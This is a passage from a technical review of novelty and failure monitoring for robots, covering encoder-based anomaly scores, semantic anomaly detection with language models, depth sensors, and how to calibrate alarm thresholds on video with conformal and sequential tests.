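Keser and colleagues also tested images that differ from Cityscapes in both content and appearance. CLIP and DINOv2 missed none of the images from the Indian Driving Dataset, and Grounding DINO missed at most 5%. The researchers expected this, because two shifts together take an image further from the reference set.

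But Indian and German driving photographs also differ in their cameras, roads and buildings, so a score could separate the two collections perfectly without responding to any new kind of vehicle. Measuring the effect of content alone would require reference images from the same camera on the same roads.

Even so, the score gave some indication of perception errors. Keser and colleagues ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on the Indian images and ranked the images by familiarity, using Grounding DINO with a flow. For the ResNet-50 version, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions was 43.6% on all images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter, so gaining about six percentage points meant discarding three-quarters of the images.

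### What about indoor robots?

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison of encoders on manipulation video. A fixed camera above a table produces much more uniform images than a camera on a car driving through fifty cities, so small changes may stand out more. The reference set is also usually much less varied, which could make harmless changes look unfamiliar.

The drone experiment by Mantegazza and colleagues provides a small comparison outside driving. Their autoencoder detected mist but missed a strip of tape when it scored whole, shrunken frames.

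The closest study on real manipulation is *Predictive Red Teaming* by Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025). They ran more than 500 trials on real robots, testing two policies under twelve changed conditions that included different lighting, backgrounds, table heights and distracting objects. They first used an image-editing model to apply each change to ordinary camera frames. The score was the average cosine distance from an edited frame to its nearest neighbours among the familiar frames, measured in the policy's own features.

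Majumdar and colleagues used the share of flagged frames to predict the policy's success rate in each condition, so their main results don't measure detection by type of shift. In one example, though, the score correctly predicted that changing the table height would matter more than having a person stand closer to the table. The height change cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. A score based on a general encoder might well have been higher for the person, since such an encoder isn't trained to weight changes by their effect on the policy.

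### Telling the two shifts apart

Suppose a feature has two numbers, one that varies with the light and one that varies with the objects on the table, each with mean 0 and variance 1 over the familiar frames. The dim lamp gives (3, 0) and the corkscrew gives (0, 3), so both have a Mahalanobis distance of 3. The score measures the size of the deviation but not its direction, so no threshold on it can separate the two kinds of shift. Real encoders don't provide a separate number for light, so identifying the kind of shift from the direction would require further work.

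A second score with different sensitivities can help distinguish changed appearance from new content. In the driving benchmark, GradNorm responded to dense fog but almost never to painted-in objects, so an alarm from GradNorm would suggest a change in appearance. But it also flagged more than half of the Lost and Found images. Those images come from separate drives, so GradNorm may have responded to small differences in appearance, in which case Lost and Found doesn't test new content alone.

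Viviers et al. (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, built CovariateFlow to detect only changes in appearance. It applies a conditional normalizing flow, which models one part of the data given another, to the fine detail in an image. It accurately detected artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The method is well suited to noise and blur, which mainly change fine detail. A dimmer lamp changes the overall brightness, which may be harder for it to detect. A new object also adds new fine detail.

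Heng and Soh (2025), in *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models*, used CLIP to detect covariate shift without any training for the task. On their benchmark of six altered versions of ImageNet, models of this type beat traditional supervised methods. All six sets change appearance, so these results don't show that the detector would ignore a new object such as a corkscrew. In their preprint, Keser and colleagues suggest using the text side of such models to describe a shift in words, which would tell an operator what had changed, but they didn't test this.

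Changed appearance can also make new content harder to detect. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the AUROC of CLIP-based detectors was more than 20% lower on corrupted ImageNet images than on the originals. Some methods that had learned from a few example images also did noticeably worse on drawings and sculptures of the usual objects. A monitor tuned to find new objects in good light may therefore need a separate test in bad light.

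Averly et al. (2023), in *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, question whether a monitor should reject changed appearance and new content in the same way. A classifier can never correctly name an object from a class it doesn't have, but it may still recognise a familiar object in bad light. Averly et al. propose rejecting the inputs that the deployed model gets wrong. Viviers et al. object that the criteria for rejecting images then depend on the model and can vary widely on the same data. Model-specific rejection may be acceptable for a robot with one policy, since its operator cares about that policy's errors, but it is less useful for finding out whether the lamp has failed.

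### Familiar things in a misleading combination

A Tesla driving behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights once detected a stream of traffic lights that seemed to pass through the car. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls this a semantic anomaly, which is an unusual combination of individually familiar things. Its other example is a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, which made cars brake. A kitchen example could be a towel on a hot hob, if the reference frames include both towels and hobs but never one on top of the other.

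A feature distance can easily stay low when familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar combination. Suppose the reference set contains many trucks and many traffic lights. A patch score matches the truck's patches with stored truck patches and the lights' patches with stored light patches. If each feature described only its own patch, the total would be the same wherever the lights were. Real patch features include some information about their surroundings, and a whole-image feature may reflect the combination, so the distance can still rise. But a harmless oddity, such as a brightly painted truck, could raise it more.

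Elhafsi and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 50 anomalies: stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings. A language model, text-davinci-003, then reasoned step by step about whether anything in the list could cause the car to make a mistake.

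They compared it with two conventional monitors. One, which they call the Mahalanobis distance, fits a Gaussian mixture to compressed features from an object detector. The other, SCOD, estimates how uncertain the detector is about its own outputs. Both used a threshold that flagged 5% of frames from ordinary driving. The table shows the share of anomalies detected, and the share of frames flagged in the same drives while no anomaly was in view:

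| Monitor | Stop signs | Traffic lights | Strange objects | All anomalies | Frames wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 12% |
| Mahalanobis | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 37% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

The detection rates come from a lenient rule, which counted a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was visible as a success. A monitor that flagged 12% of frames at random would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten frames. The Mahalanobis distance was scored by the same rule and raised more false alarms than the language model, yet it caught only half as many anomalies, so the language model's lead is probably real. The distance did best on strange objects, which are new content rather than new combinations. Elhafsi and colleagues add that these objects looked rather cartoonish in the simulator.

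The language model wrongly flagged 46% of frames on ordinary drives past working traffic lights. Many of its errors began with the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that didn't exist. With perfect descriptions from the simulator, the model caught every anomaly and wrongly flagged 8% of frames overall. But those descriptions already state that the traffic light is on a truck, and detecting that is a large part of the problem.

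The ranking reversed when the task was to identify the object detector's mistakes. SCOD caught 80% of them, the Mahalanobis distance 39% and the language model 9%, with false-alarm rates of 46%, 55% and 42% respectively. The language model checks whether a described scene makes sense, so it doesn't flag a description that is wrong but plausible.

Elhafsi and colleagues also ran a simulated manipulation test in which an arm put coloured blocks into bowls. Some scenes contained an extra neutral object, unlike the blocks and bowls, and others contained a lookalike, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the neutral objects, while an autoencoder flagged 51% and 24%. The language model again had an advantage because it received descriptions from the simulator. It once ruled out confusion between a light brown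 hat and an orange bowl because the words for the two colours differ.

### From captions to actions

Later systems mostly pass the images directly to a vision-language model, without a separate captioning step. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) moved from simulated scenes to real driving edge cases, but its findings are qualitative. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that simple prompting is unreliable and often needs costly proprietary models. Its method, SAVANT, divides the reasoning into structured steps. People check the resulting labels, which are then used to train a smaller model that produces its output in one pass.

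*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) aims to get fast responses from Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The model takes a short series of frames and a prompt, and answers only "Normal" or "Anomaly". The prompt lists constraints, and a scene is an anomaly if it violates one of them, whether the scene is common or rare. This monitor has no reference set, so its output isn't a novelty score. It can flag a familiar danger and accept a harmless scene the robot has never encountered, but someone has to write suitable constraints.

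The most recent of these studies, *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), replaces unusualness as the criterion with whether the car's action suits the scene. A camera image of a traffic light on a truck is equally strange whether the car stops for the light, which is wrong, or drives past it, which may be right. A vision-language model takes a video that ends before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. A fixed rule then compares this prediction with how the car moved.

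On 235 generated video clips, this method detected 77.3% of the inappropriate actions, compared with 53.6% for a model that assessed the video in a single step. It also wrongly flagged more of the appropriate actions, 12.0% compared with 7.2%. Adejumo and colleagues describe the monitor as exploratory. It checks actions the car has already taken, so to prevent a mistake it would need to check the planned movement instead.

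## What does a depth stream add?

A depth camera records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel instead of three colour values. A white towel and a grey one of the same thickness give almost the same depth image, and a new poster on the wall leaves the image unchanged. A corkscrew that stands 20 mm above the table changes the depth image. Depth could therefore help separate new objects from changes in colour or lighting, though it can't distinguish a bottle of milk from a bottle of bleach with the same shape.

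### Missing and false distances

Depth images have gaps. According to Microsoft's *Azure Kinect DK depth camera* documentation, the camera sets a pixel to 0 when it can't compute a correct distance, for instance because the returning infrared light is too strong or too weak. Stereo cameras need visible texture to match between two images, so lighting can affect them too.

Gaps in depth images are common even at close range. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) measured a stereo camera on a robot's wrist, rated for distances of 7 to 50 cm. By the paper's fitted model, the camera's error at about 14 cm is only 0.19 mm, but 16.4% of its pixels have no depth value. A second camera, further from the scene, has fifteen times the error but only 2.1% missing pixels. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation*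 (Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab, 2026) found that 45% of pixels were invalid on average in a university corridor, and 78% along a stretch with polished floors and glass doors.

False distances are harder to spot than gaps. *When Depth Lies* (2026) notes that a transparent object can show up as missing pixels or at the distance of whatever is behind it. A mirror can produce plausible depths for surfaces that aren't there. *UA-Depth* (2026) reports that shiny and translucent materials cause biased distances and patterned noise. A wine glass on the folding table might therefore appear as a hole, as a distorted shape or not at all.

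Sunlight affects some depth cameras much more than others. In *Analysis of Depth Cameras for Proximal Sensing of Grapes*, the first-generation Kinect gave no outdoor measurements until after sunset, while the other cameras worked in direct sun.

### Why a hole can look like a new object

Suppose the folding table is 600 mm from the camera. The corkscrew covers 60 by 60 pixels and shortens the distance at each by 20 mm, so it moves the raw depth image by 20 × √3,600 = 1,200. A missing pixel drops from 600 to 0, so four of them also move the image by 600 × √4 = 1,200. A glint on a spoon could easily cause more than four missing pixels and so move the image more than the corkscrew does.

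*The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization* (Bergmann, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect on scans of manufactured goods and food. Bergmann and colleagues stored missing pixels as zeros, and two reconstruction methods produced many false positives around them. The test metric, PRO, measures how much of each defect a method covers, averaged over false-positive rates up to 30% of pixels. Random scores would give about 0.15. On depth alone, an autoencoder reached 0.203 and a method based on a generative adversarial network reached 0.143. Adding colour raised these to 0.481 and 0.474, which Bergmann and colleagues attribute to colour images having no invalid pixels.

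Ignoring every hole in the depth image isn't safe either, because a hole may be the only sign of a glass. Bergmann and colleagues labelled missing pixels as anomalous when a defect had caused them.

One option is to fill the holes. Pushparaju and colleagues estimate the missing distances from the colour image and use the remaining depth pixels to set the scale. For a monitor, the drawback is that the filled regions no longer provide evidence independent of colour. The estimates can also be wrong, and *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) argues that an invented surface can be more dangerous than a gap marked as unreliable.

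Another option is to train the encoder to tolerate gaps. Yuan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *JEPLO* for a walking robot with a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. During training they blanked out random circles and rectangles in its depth images. When 60% of pixels were missing, the features mostly stayed near those of the complete images, but at 90% they moved clearly away. Such an encoder should cause fewer false alarms, but a score based on it might not reveal a partly blocked sensor.

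An alarm about holes in the depth image can also be justified. Rasool and colleagues trained simulated robot policies on complete depth images, then removed 2% of the pixels at deployment. The policies' success rate at picking up a cube fell by 11 to 28 percentage points, depending on the image encoder. The holes were a harmful covariate shift for those policies, even though the scene hadn't changed.

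### Turning depth into a feature

The simplest encoder is a small network trained with the policy. Rasool and colleagues used one with about 0.2 million parameters. Its inputs are the distances and a mask that marks missing pixels. Depth without holes raised the success rate at cube picking by about ten percentage points over colour alone, and most of this gain remained when the noise was 20 times the level measured on the camera.

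With realistic holes in the depth images, the gain disappeared. Policies trained on these images made little use of depth, and replacing it with depth from another scene changed success by at most 2.4 points. A monitor that reads such a policy's features may therefore get little information from the depth camera. Filling the holes and marking them as valid restored most of the benefit, but the simulated holes fell at random, not on the shiny object the robot had to grasp.

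An engineer can also use an encoder pretrained on colour photographs, such as DINOv2, by copying the distance into all three colour channels. Horwitz and Hoshen (2022), in *Back to the Feature*, tested an ImageNet encoder on depth images from the MVTec 3D-AD collection and compared it with other representations. They kept the nearest-neighbour score the same and changed only the features:

| Feature | Locating defects (PRO) | Detecting defective items (AUROC) |
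|---|---:|---:|
| Colour, ImageNet encoder | 0.876 | 0.785 |
| Depth, ImageNet encoder | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| Raw depth | 0.191 | 0.528 |
| PointNeXt, points and colour | 0.380 | 0.587 |
| SpinNet, points | 0.654 | 0.524 |
| FPFH, points | 0.928 | 0.753 |
| FPFH and colour | 0.964 | 0.865 |

PointNeXt and SpinNet are neural networks for point clouds, which are lists of 3D positions computed from the depth image. FPFH needs no training. For each point, it summarises the angles between nearby surfaces in a histogram that stays the same when the object rotates. FPFH located defects better than colour did, but colour was slightly better at deciding whether an item was defective. Combining FPFH and colour gave the best result on both tests.

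The ImageNet encoder did much worse on depth than on colour. *Cheating Depth* (2023) reports that encoders pretrained on colour represent depth poorly for this purpose, and attributes slow progress to the lack of large depth datasets for pretraining. Neither result shows that newer encoders such as DINOv2 would also do poorly. The scans came from a fixed industrial sensor under diffuse light, so a robot's depth images would be harder. FPFH could also miss a mug lying on its side, as AnomalyDINO could when it uses rotated copies.

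Point clouds are already common inputs for manipulation policies. *EquiForm* (2026) explains that point clouds leave out distracting changes in appearance, but that depth noise and hidden surfaces can make the measured shapes differ from those in training.

### Safe ground for a walking robot

The most detailed comparison of colour and depth scores on a robot is in an early paper, *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, by Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020). They steered the four-legged robot ANYmal through a park, a forest and farmland for about 2.5 hours, in sunny and overcast weather. Wherever a foot had landed, they located the spot in the camera images and cut out a 32-by-32-pixel patch, which gave them 10,000 training patches of safe ground without manual labelling.

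The tests took place at a rescue training site, with a different camera model. The robot walked roughly the same path in sun, near a controlled fire, in rain, on wet ground and at twilight. Each run supplied about 500 safe patches from footholds and 500 unsafe patches that people had labelled.

Wellhausen and colleagues compared an autoencoder, a normalizing flow on learned features, and Deep SVDD, which trains an encoder to place familiar patches close to one fixed point and scores a new patch by its distance from that point. Besides colour and raw depth, they tried three inputs computed from depth. Gravity-aligned depth splits each distance into horizontal and vertical parts. Surface normals give the direction each surface faces, and the slope angle reduces that direction to one number. The table gives AUROC in sunlight as a percentage, with the best of four training variants for Deep SVDD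 and of three for the flow:

| Input | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | Flow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour | 39.0 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| Depth | 76.1 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Colour, depth | 63.9 | 71.8 | 84.6 |
| Colour, aligned depth | 68.4 | 74.6 | 87.1 |
| Colour, normals | 92.9 | 60.6 | 93.1 |
| Colour, slope | 67.8 | 69.4 | 90.1 |
| Depth, normals | 92.8 | 89.3 | 90.1 |
| Depth, slope | 79.9 | 80.6 | 84.1 |
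| Aligned depth, slope | 80.7 | 78.5 | 87.5 |
| Colour, depth, normals | 94.2 | 54.3 | 95.0 |
| Colour, depth, slope | 76.2 | 69.5 | 90.1 |
| Colour, aligned depth, normals | 94.5 | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Colour, aligned depth, slope | 78.8 | 75.3 | 92.9 |

Surface normals made the largest difference for the autoencoder, whose AUROC rose from 63.9% to 94.2% when they were added to colour and depth. The network could in principle have learned to compute the normals from depth, but it evidently didn't. With the best inputs, the autoencoder nearly matched the flow and took 9.4 ms per image on the type of computer the robot uses, compared with 42.9 ms for the flow.

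More inputs didn't always help. Adding colour to raw depth lowered the autoencoder's result from 76.1% to 63.9%, and adding it to depth and normals lowered Deep SVDD's from 89.3% to 54.3%. Wellhausen and colleagues point out that Deep SVDD can meet its training goal without using all of its inputs.

Colour alone was weak even in sunlight. The autoencoder's 39.0% is worse than chance, so it tended to rate unsafe patches as more familiar than safe ones. Concrete walls and asphalt roads look very similar at this scale, and only their orientation shows which one a robot can walk on. Wellhausen and colleagues tested only the combination of colour and raw depth in the other four conditions, so those results can't show where colour alone fails.

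Those tests began with 500 training patches and added 500 at a time from runs at the rescue site. The flow improved in every condition, most in rain, and it classified fire and smoke as unsafe even though no training run went near a fire. But the added patches came from the same site and camera as the test patches, so part of the gain may be specific to that site.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With the full training set, a threshold that accepted 5% of the unsafe patches in sunlight accepted only 43% of the safe ones, so the robot would have treated more than half of the safe patches as dangerous.

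The comparison also favours depth in two ways. It measured whether patches were safe rather than unfamiliar, and whether a robot can walk somewhere depends largely on shape. Its colour encoder had learned only from small patches, without the broad pretraining of CLIP or DINOv2. Later systems for judging ground have often relied on colour. *Watch Your STEPP* (2025) uses colour images, and *FLINT* (2026) combines a frozen image network with a single colour camera and no depth sensor. Their success shows that colour can be enough to judge ground, but depth might still help.

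### One fused score or two separate ones?

Early fusion feeds colour and depth into one encoder, as Wellhausen and colleagues did. Late fusion keeps two encoders and combines their features or scores. Horwitz and Hoshen combined features from separate sources before measuring distance. Combining them requires some care with scale, because a colour distance that normally varies by 10 units would outweigh a depth distance that varies by 0.5.

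With two separate scores, an engineer has to choose whether the alarm needs a flag from either score or from both. Suppose each flags 5% of familiar frames. An alarm on either score would flag between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how often both scores flag the same frame. Requiring both would flag at most 5%, and only 0.25% if the scores were independent. But it would miss a sheet of paper on the table, which changes the colour image and hardly changes the depth.

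Separate scores also hint at the cause for an operator. A high colour score with normal depth suggests a dim lamp or a flat new object. If only the depth score is high, the cause could be glare or a white saucer on a white table. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) describes an earlier method that treats disagreement between predictions from different sensors as a sign of unfamiliar input. The paper describes the area as new, with little prior work.

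### Little evidence from robot arms

Most recent work on unfamiliar objects in 3D data concerns lidar on cars. In *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Li, Xiang and colleagues report that image methods transfer poorly to lidar and that existing lidar methods have high false-positive rates. Their method uses the difference in energy between two groups of logits, and trains with artificial anomalies made by moving points in ordinary scans. A follow-up, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), corrects for some familiar classes being rare. It reached an average precision of 61.3% on individual points in the STU driving benchmark, more than ten times the previous best. Both methods need a classifier, which a manipulation policy usually lacks.

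*Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare example on a real arm. The system's encoder turns a point cloud into 64 numbers and the robot's own state into another 64. A second network predicts the next feature from recent features and planned actions, and the score is the squared distance between the predicted feature and the observed one. Unlike a comparison with stored frames, this score could detect a towel slipping from the gripper and landing in a familiar position, because the network would not have predicted the landing.

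When Hu and colleagues moved objects during real tasks, the full system succeeded in 83.3% of trials, compared with 3.3% without its predictions. These figures measure how often the system recovered from a disturbance, which also depended on a separate tool for locating objects, so they don't show how accurate the alarm was. No published test seems to compare colour, depth and fused novelty scores on the same manipulation recordings.

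## How is an alarm threshold set on a video stream?

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for single images can be far too high for video. At 10 frames a second, a one-minute rollout has 600 frames. If a monitor flags 1% of normal frames and the frames are independent, about 99.8% of normal rollouts trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰). To bring that down to 5%, the monitor could flag only about one normal frame in 11,700.

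Consecutive frames in real video are correlated. A reflection that raises the score of one frame usually raises the next ones too, so alarms come in bursts. If every burst lasted three seconds, flagging 1% of frames would mean one burst per five rollouts on average, and about 18% of rollouts would have an alarm. An engineer has to measure the alarm rate per rollout directly, because the rate per frame doesn't determine it. For a robot that works without breaks, the useful figure is the number of separate alarms per hour, which is 12 in this example.

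### Several warnings per episode

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), Mahato and Ren tested failure warnings for OpenVLA in simulation. They scored each step with a trained probe on the model's activations, rather than with a novelty score, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores across all steps in episodes with unaltered images. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, and no new warning could start for the next five.

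Depending on the probe and the layer, warnings covered 2.6% to 4.9% of the steps, with 3.3 to 6.1 separate warnings per episode. These figures imply episodes of roughly 380 steps, so a small percentage of steps can include several warnings. The probe that warned least was also the best at ranking steps, with an AUROC of 0.972 for identifying the steps just before a failure when part of the image was blocked.

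The counts come from the same episodes used to set the threshold, so they don't measure the alarm rate on new episodes. The alarms also aren't all false, because "clean" means only that the images were unaltered, and OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 clean episodes when no monitor intervened.

### A threshold on the highest score

The simplest way to control the rate per rollout is to reduce each rollout to one number, its highest score. An engineer records this maximum for *n* successful calibration rollouts and sorts the results. For a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold γ is the *k*-th smallest maximum, where

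*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. At runtime the alarm sounds as soon as any frame scores above γ.

This is the basic form of conformal prediction. If a new successful rollout is of the same kind as the calibration rollouts, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds γ only if it takes one of the top *n* + 1 − *k* places, which has probability at most α. Similarities between neighbouring frames do not invalidate this bound, because the ranking uses one maximum per rollout.

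*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful rollouts per task and α = 5%. This gives *k* = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 rollout maxima.

### How many calibration rollouts are enough?

With *n* calibration rollouts, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). That is 9.1% for 10 rollouts, and guaranteeing 5% takes 19 rollouts. The real-robot threshold in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* is nominally the 95th percentile of 10 rollouts, so its expected false-alarm rate is at least 9.1%. Even 5% may be too high. A robot that folds one towel a minute for eight hours makes 480 attempts, so a 5% rate would mean up to 24 needless stops per shift. Guaranteeing a rate of one needless stop per shift would take 479 calibration rollouts.

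Leaving out the "+ 1" makes the threshold too low. The plain 95th percentile of 20 maxima is the 19th smallest value, and a new rollout exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses such an uncorrected percentile and so describes its error level as approximate. With 20 rollouts, the corrected threshold is the largest maximum, so a single odd rollout can raise it. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that outliers among its 20 calibration rollouts raised some thresholds so much that the monitor missed many failures.

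The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 rollouts and a nominal 5%, about one calibration set in seven (0.9¹⁹ = 13.5%) sets a threshold that flags more than 10% of successful rollouts. This may partly explain why Podolinsky and colleagues found that thresholds of this type met their target in only 57% to 71% of runs, even on familiar tasks. To be 90% sure of flagging fewer than 5% of successful rollouts, an engineer would need 45 calibration rollouts and a threshold at the highest score in any of them.

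### A threshold that follows the task

A constant threshold must be high enough for the most unusual-looking part of a normal rollout. Suppose the towel robot's score averages 10 during the approach and 30 during the fold, when the arms hide part of the table. A threshold of 40 works for the fold, but a score of 25 during the approach would raise no alarm even though it is far above normal for that stage.

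FAIL-Detect, the system by Xu and colleagues, uses a threshold that varies over time, called a conformal band:

1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into groups A and B.
2. From group A, compute the average score μ<sub>*t*</sub> at each time step *t*, and a scale *s*<sub>*t*</sub>. The scale is either constant or larger at steps where successful rollouts differ more.
3. For each rollout in group B, find the largest excess over the average at any time, *D* = max<sub>*t*</sub> (score<sub>*t*</sub> − μ<sub>*t*</sub>)/*s*<sub>*t*</sub>.
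4. Take the (1 − α) quantile of these values as the width *h*. The threshold at time *t* is μ<sub>*t*</sub> + *h s*<sub>*t*</sub>.

(The paper's printed formula for *D* subtracts in the opposite order, which would measure drops below the average.) With *s*<sub>*t*</sub> = 1 and *h* = 10, the towel robot's threshold is 20 during the approach and 40 during the fold, so the score of 25 now triggers an alarm. Each *D* covers a whole rollout, so α still limits the share of successful rollouts that cross the threshold at any point. Setting a separate 95th-percentile threshold at each time step would not limit this share to α, because a rollout has hundreds of chances to exceed one of them.

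Only the rollouts in group B count towards the finite-sample limit. On the real robot, group B had between 12 and 23 rollouts. The nominal rate was 5%, but the lowest rate that can be guaranteed with 12 rollouts is 7.7%. Xu and colleagues note that changing α had little effect on the real robot, because with so few rollouts the smaller values of α all give the same quantile.

The band also requires rollouts to keep a similar pace. If the robot starts folding five seconds late, it will still be folding, with a score near 30, when the threshold drops for the next phase. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold because changed conditions can alter the robot's speed. *VLA-FAIL* does the same because its episodes vary in length. Xu and colleagues tested both types of threshold on an existing score that measures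 how consistent successive action plans are. The band raised alarms earlier in all eight simulated settings but improved weighted accuracy in only five.

### Brief and lasting novelty

All the thresholds so far use a single frame, so a momentary glint can stop the robot. Combining frames before applying the threshold makes this less likely.

A sliding window adds up the most recent scores. Römer and colleagues use one in FIPER because policies can often handle a brief unfamiliar view, whereas several in a row are likely to cause errors that build on each other. A running total adds up all scores since the start of the rollout. A cumulative sum in the statistical sense, known as CUSUM, subtracts an allowance κ from each score and never falls below zero:

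*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *s*<sub>*t*</sub> − κ).

The allowance is slightly above the normal average, so *S* stays near zero on familiar frames and climbs when scores remain high. In the invented example below, every familiar frame scores 1 and something new appears halfway through a 600-frame rollout. The entries show how many frames pass before the alarm:

| Rule | One frame at 8 | Score stays at 3 | Score stays at 1.7 |
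|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single frame above 4 | 1 | never | never |
| Last 10 frames above 20 in total | never | 6 | never |
| Total since the start above 660 | never | 121 | 212 |
| CUSUM above 10, with κ = 1.5 | never | 7 | 51 |

The window reacts within a second to a clear, lasting change but never detects the slight one. CUSUM detects both, which is useful for a slowly fogging lens, but it would also raise an alarm if somebody opened a curtain and the score settled harmlessly at 1.7.

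The running total is slow to raise an alarm because it must first use up the margin for the whole rollout. It also rises with time alone, so an ordinary rollout of 661 frames would trigger an alarm. This probably explains why, in tests by Xu and colleagues, the running-total method by Agia and colleagues usually raised its alarm after a successful rollout would have ended.

All these rules still need calibration. An engineer can apply the same rule to the calibration rollouts and use each rollout's highest window sum, total or CUSUM value instead of its highest frame score. The same conformal guarantee then holds.

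### Betting against the familiar

A martingale test also accumulates evidence over time, but its threshold comes from probability theory. For each frame, the monitor computes a conformal p-value, which locates the new score among *n* calibration scores. In a conservative version that Prinster, Han and colleagues describe in *WATCH* (2025),

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

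An imaginary gambler then bets that *p* will be small. For example, the gambler could start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by 0.5/√*p* at every frame. If the frames are familiar and independent, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the factor averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the robot runs. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

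A frame with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5. If five ordinary frames with *p* = 0.5 follow, each multiplies the wealth by 0.71, and it falls below 1. If a second frame with *p* = 0.01 follows instead, the wealth reaches 25 and the alarm sounds. The wealth therefore grows exponentially while novel frames continue and shrinks once they stop.

Neighbouring video frames break the assumption behind this guarantee. Koutsoukos explains in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that frames from a moving robot are correlated in time, so the wealth can keep growing even on familiar input. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tried two workarounds in a driving simulator. The first uses an autoencoder to produce several random reconstructions of a single frame, computes the wealth from their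 p-values, and then adds up the results from frame to frame with a CUSUM. The second computes the wealth only over a short sliding window.

Cai and Koutsoukos report few false alarms and short delays, but they choose the final threshold from data, so Ville's bound no longer applies. The reconstructions also may not be independent evidence, because if a familiar frame is harder to reconstruct than most, all its reconstructions will have large errors and small p-values.

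*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) measures how badly dependence can break the guarantee. Han and Qu ran a martingale test at α = 5% on the errors of models that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. The test raised an alarm in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data, where the guarantee would allow about seven. On independent artificial scores, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The full system also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift, although drift might justify some of the alarms on real data. CUSUM-type tests failed in the same way on the real data. Camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart are also strongly dependent, though these experiments did not use camera features.

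Martingale tests also detect changes slowly after a long normal period. With the bet above, 600 familiar frames shrink the wealth so much that the alarm would need about 74 consecutive frames at *p* = 0.01 instead of two. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve this by dividing the initial wealth among bets that start at different times. After 4,000 to 8,000 familiar samples, their test detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales, but it still assumes independent samples. CUSUM avoids the slowdown because its statistic never falls below zero. Its usual guarantee is weaker, though, because CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm and the guarantee limits only how often this happens on average.

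### What the guarantee leaves out

The conformal guarantee for a rollout limits false alarms only on new successful rollouts of the same kind as the calibration set, so it doesn't hold after the lamp, the towels or the camera change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also includes hardware wear, sensor drift and changed operator behaviour among such changes, and recommends adaptive calibration or refitting for long deployments. Xu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by calibrating a separate band on successes from each changed setting, but this requires knowing the setting in advance and collecting enough successful rollouts in it.

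The guarantee does not limit missed failures either, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The calibration set contains no failures, so it provides no information about how high failures will score.

### Thresholds that adapt during deployment

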